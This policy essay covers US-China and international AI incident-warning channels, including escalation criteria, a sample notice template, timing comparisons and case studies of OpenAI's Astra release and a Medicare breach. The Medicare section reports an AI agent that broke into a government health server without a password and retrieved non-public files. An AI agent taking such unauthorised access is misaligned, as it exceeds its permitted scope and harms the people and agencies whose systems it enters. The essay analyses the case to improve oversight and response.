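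Another advantage of the CAC is that it oversees CNCERT, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. CNCERT already deals with similar teams abroad, so the CAC could build on existing technical contacts. American officials would worry about what happened to any details they sent, because Chinese rules require makers of software and network equipment to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that the intelligence services see those reports. Chinese officials would have similar worries about CAISI, which works with the NSA. Both sides could reduce the risk by sending the repair or a description of the affected product without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

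The proposed channel would be voluntary and narrow. Officials would use it to share technical facts, not to assign blame for an attack, and would exchange routine messages to keep it working. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which requires "an urgent large-scale response". Examples include a criminal group stealing a model's weights, or a system starting to attack infrastructure in several countries.

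That definition would leave out most capability reports, because a dangerous test result does not endanger anybody by itself. The routine messages might include such a result, but nobody would have to treat it as urgent. A second category would cover these results, though both governments would probably resist it because the results reveal how advanced their models are.

Karson and Koh also concede that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because negotiations take time. They are right, as long as neither side treats the lack of a warning as evidence of safety. In the channel's early years, a government might send no warning because it had not heard from its own companies.

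### Would civilian hosts be safer?

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to host both ends of the channel because a political crisis may be especially likely to disrupt military channels. Their history of existing channels only partly supports this.

China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. That hotline connects the two countries' political leaders, not their armed forces, so the unanswered calls are evidence that Beijing may refuse to talk in a crisis whichever agency runs the channel.

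The Defense Telephone Link is a better test because it does connect the two militaries. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Setting up a call also requires 48 hours' notice.

Being civilian gave talks with China little protection in 2022. In response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled three military dialogues and also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including talks on climate change and drug trafficking.

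Military contacts have since recovered. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, as The Korea Times reported. These meetings took place while relations were unusually warm, so they don't show that the military channels would stay open during the next dispute.

The better reason to choose civilian agencies is that a foreign state may find their message more believable than one from the military. If an American model accidentally started attacking Chinese power companies, a call from the Pentagon might sound like a threat or an excuse. A diplomat and a model tester could more plausibly say that nobody had ordered an attack and send technical records to support this.

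The hotline's history is also a reason to prefer written messages to telephone calls. A Chinese official who answers the telephone after a crisis has to say something, and may be afraid to do so before the leadership has decided what to say. An official can receive a written warning without taking a position. The system could confirm delivery automatically, and engineers could start repairs while politicians were still deciding how to respond.

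The US government has since complicated the proposal by putting Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of the domestic reporting system. The State Department could still run the channel to China, because collecting companies' reports is separate from notifying China. But if the reports reach the Pentagon first, diplomats may learn of a danger only when defence officials choose to tell them. The director of national intelligence also chairs the SI Force, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that defence and intelligence officials had decided what the diplomats may send.

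Michael could deal with most of this by having every report go to CAISSI and the State Department at the same time as the Pentagon. The armed forces need not be excluded completely. The nuclear centre has worked for decades with an Air Force officer as deputy, and its Russian counterpart is part of a defence ministry. A civilian should lead the AI office and sign its messages, and military advisers can contribute their knowledge of attackers.

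### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The officials were meeting for trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

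Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up the channel and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet refers to "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to "AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

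The missing definition matters more than the difference in names. A Chinese official might think that "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models, and so not report an attack by an older one. Agreeing on a list of events to report would settle this better than arguing about the name.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing models before release. That exchange could eventually help with capability reports, because officials who know how the other side tests its models can judge a warning faster.

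As he describes it, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who staffs the channel, which incidents count or what either side does after an alert. Restricting alerts to a country's own models would also exclude, for example, a case in which American investigators found a criminal group using a stolen Chinese model against hospitals in both countries. The investigators should be able to tell Beijing without first proving who was at fault.

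Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Even if the leaders meant it, a duty officer deciding whether to send an alert has no text to consult.

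The officials publicly named so far work on economic policy. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the first AI dialogue in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short report from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. The report also says the two governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. By early December, neither government appeared to have published the results of that session or named an office to run the channel.

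Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders and already meet often, which is probably why they agreed so quickly. But neither the US Treasury nor a vice-premier's office tests AI models, and trade disputes could easily damage a channel they ran. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, officials on either side might also be tempted to stop answering AI alerts.

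Karson and Koh expect Washington to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same dangers, and they see signs of this. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Their argument is plausible, but a government that fears a danger can still use the channel to bargain if it thinks the other side is more afraid.

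Bessent and He should keep negotiating the rules and hand the daily work to the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry and their technical partners. Those bodies could begin with harmless messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A monthly test message and a list of the models each country has recently released would be enough to check whether the other side responds.

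### What a joint centre would look like

A joint centre needs a contact point, an assessor and an official who can speak for the government, but not a new building. The table outlines a possible centre for each of four governments, made up of existing agencies. None of the four has announced such an arrangement.

| | Contact point | Assessor | Speaks for the government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
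| United States | A desk in or beside the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center | CAISSI, with the NSA's advice on attackers | State Department | The Pentagon may see reports first, and CAISSI is small |
| European Union | Emergency Response Coordination Centre | AI Office, with ENISA | Commission | Member states hold most of the intelligence |
| United Kingdom | The Foreign Office's round-the-clock response centre | AISI, with the NCSC | Foreign Office | AISI has no legal right to test a model |
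| China | A duty desk in the foreign ministry | CAC, with CNCERT and outside research institutes | Foreign ministry | Many experts work outside government |

Britain could probably set up its version fastest. AISI and the NCSC already work together, as on Zero Energy, and the Foreign Office would mainly have to learn how to handle their findings. Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the Foreign Office should sign messages to governments that distrust British intelligence. The American version would cost more because CAISSI needs more evaluators, but the diplomatic side is mostly in place.

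China would have to bring outside researchers into the centre or give officials a quick way to consult them. The researchers should be free to report findings directly to the CAC, since a foreign ministry official who can't understand the evidence might be afraid to pass on bad news.

The centre's night desk is expensive if a government creates it from scratch. Staffing one post day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping both a diplomat and a model tester on duty would therefore take about ten people, and most of them would spend most nights waiting.

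It is cheaper to add AI messages to the work of a desk that is already open and keep model testers on call at home. With six qualified testers, each would be on call for about nine weeks a year. The government would need to pay them for this and give them secure equipment. It should also test the arrangement at night without warning them, because a tester who takes three hours to reach a secure computer is too slow to handle a report of stolen weights.

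The centre also needs rules about whose staff do what. The diplomat should not rewrite the technical finding, and the tester should not decide which countries are friendly enough to receive it. If both see the message before it is sent, the tester can correct any sentence that understates the danger, and the diplomat can remove any that sounds like an accusation. They can do this within an hour if they have practised with a standard form.

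A joint centre can still fail in ways that a single agency would not. Its member agencies may lend it their weakest staff or argue about who pays for it. The foreign minister should be clearly responsible for its performance, because otherwise each agency could blame the others for a late warning.

### One national office or several

A country could let several agencies send official warnings. Its AI regulator might write to foreign AI regulators, its testing institute to foreign testing institutes and its cyber agency to foreign cyber agencies. Each would know its subject and its counterparts, and a warning could still get out if one agency was slow or unwilling to send it.

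Notification quickly becomes confusing when each country has several offices that can send messages abroad. If twenty countries have one office each, there are 190 links between offices, one for each pair of countries. If each country has three offices, any of which may write to any office abroad, there are 1,710. Staff would have to know which messages commit a government and which are informal exchanges between colleagues.

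Several offices may also describe the same danger differently. Suppose a regulator warns that a model "may" be able to break into hospital networks, and the country's cyber agency warns that it can. A recipient could think that the agencies disagree, or that there are two models. A single office can settle the wording before notifying other states.

A single office is also easier to find. If cyberattacks, biological dangers and stolen models each had their own office, a government in a hurry could write to the wrong one, especially since it may not yet know which problem it is dealing with.

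The main objection to relying on a single office is that it can fail or obstruct warnings. A model that can break into common operating systems could break into the office's computers, so the office needs a second address on a separate network and a telephone line that doesn't depend on either network. Officials who want to suppress a warning would also have only one office to pressure. Technical agencies should therefore keep talking directly to their foreign counterparts and send the national office a copy, much as American nuclear regulators could contact theirs while keeping the State Department informed. Evaluators abroad would then notice if no official warning followed.

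An AI office should not replace the existing routes for reporting other dangers. If somebody used a model to make a virus and the virus escaped, the health focal point would still have to notify WHO. The AI office could tell other governments which model was used and whether it was still available. The two offices should agree in advance that whichever hears first will call the other at once, because health officials may find the first patient when only the AI office can explain the case.

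## Deciding, clearing and sending the notification

An office that can speak for the government and call on model testers still needs a written procedure. The table shows the steps from the arrival of a developer's report to the end of the warning. People abroad can't complain about a late warning if they don't know about the danger, so the procedure has to make delays visible at home.

| Step | Who acts | What can stall it | How the delay shows |
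|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Developer and receiving body | The report goes to an inbox that nobody watches | A gap between the time of sending and the time of opening |
| Assessment | Assessor | Testers have no access to the model, or wait for the company's final verdict | No finding after 48 hours |
| Decision | A named official, using written criteria | Officials argue about whether the report meets the criteria | A finding in the log with no decision beside it |
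| Clearance | Foreign ministry and intelligence agencies | One office does not reply | The deadline passes without an approval or a written objection |
| Sending | Contact point | An address is out of date | No automatic receipt |
| Confirmation | The recipient's contact point | The duty officer cannot reach a specialist | A receipt, but no reply from anyone who understands the message |
| Updates or withdrawal | Assessor and contact point | Staff move on to other work | The promised time of the next message passes |

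The contact point should log when each step ends, and someone outside the procedure, such as a parliamentary committee with security clearance, should read the log every few months.

Handover ends when an official opens the report. The official only needs to check that it identifies the model, describes the danger and gives the phone number of someone at the company who can answer questions that night. If anything is missing, the official should forward the report anyway and ask for the rest. Ortega would require companies to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary.

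The assessor could work to the IHR's 48-hour limit. When the time is up, it should deliver a finding, even if only that the evidence is still unclear.

### Eight criteria for escalation

Officials can defend a decision more easily if they agreed on the criteria beforehand. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates because they recur in fields such as health, finance and cybersecurity. An official goes through them in order and reaches one of three outcomes: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they need information or help, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

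The table applies the criteria to OpenAI's first notice about Astra, of 7 August 2026.

| Criterion | Answer for Astra on 7 August |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | The danger comes from an AI model, although nothing has happened yet |
| 2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military systems? | No |
| 3. Has a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen its weights, or has the developer lost control? | No |
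| 4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? | Possibly, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| 5. Has harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? | No |
| 6. Does containment require international coordination? | Not yet, because there is nothing to contain |
| 7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | No damage has occurred |
| 8. Has a near miss revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries? | No, because nobody narrowly averted an incident |

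An event that meets the third criterion is escalated. Any other event must cause severe harm and spread across borders to be escalated. A near miss can lead to an alert, and so can an event that matters across borders but has not caused severe harm. A generous official might issue an alert about Astra on the second ground, since the software at risk runs everywhere, but a strict one would discard the notice, even though it concerned one of the most dangerous models of the year.

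This result follows from the framework's focus on models already in use. Gomez and colleagues also left out novelty, because novelty alone doesn't justify escalation. That makes sense for incidents, but a new capability calls for a different warning from one that attackers already have.

The team tried the framework on ten cases. Five led to escalation, including a campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage. Two led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database in less than three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens for a platform used by AI agents. The team discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

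Ten cases are enough to find gaps in the criteria but not to measure how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The team that wrote the criteria also applied them, and it acknowledges that other assessors might reach different answers.

The fourth criterion is the most useful for a notifying agency because it lets an official judge several small incidents together if they have the same cause, much as EU rules require banks to do with computer failures. Five minor break-ins by the same model could then justify a warning that none of them would justify alone. But the agency can only spot the pattern if developers' reports reach one place. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident. Usually only the developer can observe a capability in an unreleased model.

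### A rule for capability reports

Two added rules would make the framework work for capability reports. An official should send an alert when the developer or the assessor cannot rule out that a model has crossed the highest threshold for a dangerous ability. The official should escalate when the assessor confirms the ability and outsiders have the model or will have it within two weeks. Under these rules, OpenAI's first Astra notice would have led to an alert on 7 August. If an assessor had confirmed OpenAI's verdict of 1 September, the official would have escalated, because the release began two days later.

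Ortega's definition of an incident would also help after a model is released, because it covers any event that weakens a claim in the company's national security case. If the case claimed that a model could not break into hospital networks and a new test showed that it could, the company would have to report the result even if no hospital had been harmed.

An alert on uncertain evidence is reasonable because it costs recipients little. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm that a justified warning prevents, and *C* the harm that a false alarm causes. Sending the warning makes sense if

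*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a justified alert prevents nine times as much harm as a false one causes, the government should send it whenever the danger is more than 10% likely to be real. A false alarm does more damage if the warning would lead hospitals to shut down their systems. If that damage equalled the harm a justified alert prevents, the danger would have to be more likely than not. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but writing down rough values forces officials to state how much harm they think a false alarm would do.

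### When the assessor and the diplomats disagree

Suppose CAISI finds that a model meets the criteria, but the State Department wants to wait until after next week's summit. CAISI should have the final word on the technical finding, while the State Department should choose the channel, the tone and who signs the notification. If a report meets the criteria, neither agency should be able to block the warning because it is embarrassing.

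Some disagreements are harder to settle, such as when the evidence is borderline or a hostile government might use the warning to attack others. A senior official who answers to the head of government, and belongs to neither agency, should decide these cases within about six hours. The official could change the notification's recipients or contents. For example, a state that is attacking foreign networks might get the repair but no description of the flaw. If the official decides to send nothing, an independent reviewer should later read the reasons.

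Warning a rival can carry real risks, so elected leaders may object, with some reason, that this system takes away their control of foreign policy. But they would still approve the criteria, choose the senior official and be able to overrule the system openly. They would lose only the ability to delay a warning without anyone taking responsibility.

The more common problem is likely to be an office that never answers. If every office has to approve a notice, any one of them can block it by not replying. Suppose four offices must clear each notice and each has a 90% chance of replying in time, independently of the others. The chance that all four reply in time is about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so about a third of notices will be late even if nobody objects.

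The notice should therefore go out unless an office objects before a deadline. Governments already accept this rule in NATO, which adopts many texts under a "silence procedure". For AI warnings, four hours would probably be enough for an alert and one hour for an escalation. The time should start only when a person in each office has confirmed receiving the text. Officials who object should identify the sentence at fault and give a reason, since they might otherwise object automatically to gain time.

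Releasing a notice by default could reveal a secret that a busy official overlooked. To reduce this risk, the contact point should divide the notice into a short warning on a standard form and a confidential annex. The warning would go out unless an official objected, but the annex would need explicit approval.

### What the notice should contain

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025. Its 29 criteria include what happened, when and where, which AI system was involved, and how severe the harm was. For a template that the United States and China could share, Karson and Koh recommend starting from this framework, the AI Incident Database, and a classification of AI harms from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

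Common fields would help recipients compare warnings from different countries. But the OECD's framework is mainly for recording and studying incidents, so a warning about a capability also has to cover the quality of the evidence, the planned release and what recipients should do. The table gives a possible first message about a fictional model.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reference and time | US-2027-014, first message, 3 March, 14:20 UTC |
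| Real or exercise | Real |
| Kind of warning | Alert about a capability; no known harm |
| Model | Heron 4, version of 26 February |
| What it can do | Took over a simulated hospital network in 4 of 10 attempts, with safeguards off |
| Evidence | Developer's tests; CAISSI has begun its own |
| Who can use it | The developer's staff; release planned for 30 March; no sign of theft |
| Who is exposed | Hospitals that use a named remote-access program |
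| What to do | Install the update of 2 March by 10 March |
| Who may read this | Officials and hospital security staff; not for publication |
| Publicity | The developer plans an announcement on 12 March |
| Questions and next message | Duty telephone number; update due 5 March, 14:00 UTC |

The notice fits on one page, and a duty officer with no knowledge of AI can see whom to call. The "evidence" field prevents a recipient from mistaking the developer's claim for the government's own finding. If a field is empty, the sender should write "not known" and send the notice anyway.

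Cybersecurity teams already use shared labels to show who may read a message. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, "red" limits a message to the people who receive it, "amber" to their organisation and those clients who need it, and "green" to the wider security community, while "clear" allows publication. An AI notice could use the same labels.

### What to leave out

The developer report behind this notice would contain much more than a foreign hospital needs. The assessor and the diplomats could divide its contents as follows.

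| Kind of information | Example | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for defence | The product and versions at risk, the update, signs of an attack | All recipients, in the first message |
| Trade secrets | How the company trained the model | Nobody outside the assessor's team |
| Classified facts | Which foreign group is looking for such a flaw, and how the NSA knows | Allies, through intelligence channels |
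| Useful to an attacker | Working attack code, or the instructions that led the model to find the flaw | A few engineers who must write or check the repair |

A notification can often include classified facts in a weaker form. For example, a hospital that reads "Attackers may already be looking for this flaw" will know to hurry, but won't learn how the sender found out.

The decision is hardest when a flaw has no fix yet. Attackers can learn where to look from the affected product's name alone, but users who don't know about the danger won't know to disconnect it. The sender should normally give the maker a few days to prepare an update and warn governments once the update is ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the sender should name the product at once and recommend turning it off.

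The rush to repair PHP in October 2026 showed how disruptive such a warning can be. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reported that a powerful OpenAI model had been used to find the critical flaw. Governments and companies running PHP needed the repair and could apply it without knowing how the model worked.

### Sending, updating and withdrawing

The contact point should send the notice in writing and then phone. WHO's exercises reached more focal points by email than by phone, but calling is a quicker way to find out if nobody has read the message. For an escalation, the sender should expect a reply from a person within an hour and from a specialist within four hours. If nobody replies, the sender should try the country's embassy and its national cyber team.

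Updates should go out at the promised time even if the assessor has learned nothing new, because recipients will otherwise wonder whether they missed a message. Each update should carry the same reference number and put any change in the first line.

The sender should withdraw a warning if the danger turns out not to exist, and tell the same recipients why. Agencies will be tempted to leave a mistaken warning uncorrected, which might lead hospitals to keep a useful system switched off for weeks. Every notice should also expire on a set date unless the assessor renews it. Claims that only one model can do something go out of date especially fast; Mythos, for example, lost its lead on AISI's test within about a month.

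### How long three routes would take

The legal deadlines in California, the EU and the IHR cover different parts of the procedure, so comparing whole routes requires assumptions. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use the model in an attack that injures people. Assume also that Cal OES takes one day to forward the report to a federal assessor, every assessment takes the IHR's two days, and clearance and sending take one day. An IHR-style route would require the company to report "immediately", shown as one day in the table.

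| Step | California | EU | IHR-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | 15 days | 5 days | 1 day (assumed) |
| Forwarding to the assessor | 1 day (assumed) | None | None |
| Assessment | 2 days (assumed) | 2 days (assumed) | 2 days |
| Clearance and sending | 1 day (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) | 1 day |
| Total | 19 days | 8 days | 4 days |

These totals use the full time allowed at each step, and a worried company could report sooner. California also requires a report to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But California's 15-day deadline runs from the injury, not the theft. If the attack came 30 days after the theft and the company noticed each immediately, the EU's warning would go out 8 days after the theft and California's 49 days after it.

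The assumptions are optimistic. AISI took six days to publish its findings on Mythos, and more than a quarter of IHR focal points said they usually needed 48 to 72 hours to notify WHO. If assessment takes six days and clearance takes three, the totals become 25, 14 and 10 days.

California would gain little from a faster assessor, because the company's reporting period takes up 15 of the 19 days. The state should shorten that period first. In the IHR-style route, the assessment takes up half of the total time, so having testers on call and better access to models would make more difference.

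Even four days may be too slow for an unrepaired flaw. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His round figure is weak evidence about any particular flaw, but if it is even roughly right, a government that knows attackers have found a flaw should send the first message without waiting for the assessment.

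### The Medicare breach

The breach of Australia's health portal gives real times for some of these steps. It happened on 18 June 2026, California time, which was early on 19 June in Canberra. The agent had been researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from another Australian health body, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to run its commands without a password and retrieved non-public files.

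Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament, to reconstruct much of what followed. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles | 74 |
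| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff begin to examine the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

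OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing the Guardian, reports that the company faced criticism for not raising the breach when Altman and Marles met in person.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the e-mail.

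In five paragraphs, that e-mail described what the model had done on the server, said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. It also called the event a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like the many reports of flaws that nobody has exploited. A field marked "incident" and a telephone call could have saved more than a day.

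The Australian government then took several more days to share the news among its agencies. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, five days after the e-mail, according to Dnews, a Greek news site. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which would have been the natural assessor, was among the last to hear. Services Australia's staff were right to check the flaw, but they could have forwarded the e-mail in the meantime.

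The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so a notice should include any plans for publicity.

If the IHR-style route had started when OpenAI documented the breach, a warning could have reached the Australian government by 16 August, 34 days before the prime minister's office learned of it. The route would not have affected the first 54 days. OpenAI was later spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for other cases, and it has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

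In Australia's case, the company sent the warning, not the US government. For a single victim, direct contact is quicker than diplomacy. But the organisation receiving the warning may not know who else in its government needs it, so the company should send a copy to the national contact point.

Australia is working on better rules. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendation mentions misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents but is not limited to them, so the rules could also cover capability reports. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation does not yet create a duty or set a start date. HeadTopics reports that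 national standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the government, and that companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. The length of the reporting period is still unclear.

### The Astra notice

OpenAI handled Astra more openly. It told the Trump administration about the planned delay, published its doubts on 7 August, confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began the release on 3 September.

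Every other government could read OpenAI's post on 7 August, but it is unclear whether OpenAI or Washington contacted any of them directly. Altman and Marles met on the day OpenAI confirmed the result, but it is also unclear whether they discussed it.

A public post reaches everyone at once, and no official can block it. It also reaches attackers, so it can't include confidential advice about what to fix, and a foreign official has nobody to call with questions. A government notice could have added an independent assessment of the evidence and a list of the software most at risk.

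The date of that notice would have depended heavily on which event triggered the process. The next table keeps the earlier assumptions of two days for assessment and one for clearance, plus a day for forwarding in California. It also assumes that Astra's release in Europe began on 3 September and that the company sent California a summary at the end of the quarter.

| What starts the clock | Government has the report | Warning leaves | Compared with the release |
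|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out the danger | 7 August | 10 August | 24 days before |
| OpenAI confirms it | 1 September | 4 September | 1 day after |
| The EU's Model Report | 3 to 24 September | 6 to 27 September | 3 to 24 days after |
| California's quarterly summary | 30 September | 4 October | 31 days after |

The California date is generous, because Cal OES probably may not pass the summary to the federal government at all.

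Only the first trigger would have given foreign defenders time to prepare before the release. But it would have required the assessor to work over a weekend, since 7 August was a Friday, and to approve an alert while OpenAI was still unsure. If OpenAI had later concluded that Astra was below the threshold, the government would have had to withdraw the alert. Recipients would have lost some time checking and updating their systems, but most of those updates would have been worth installing anyway.
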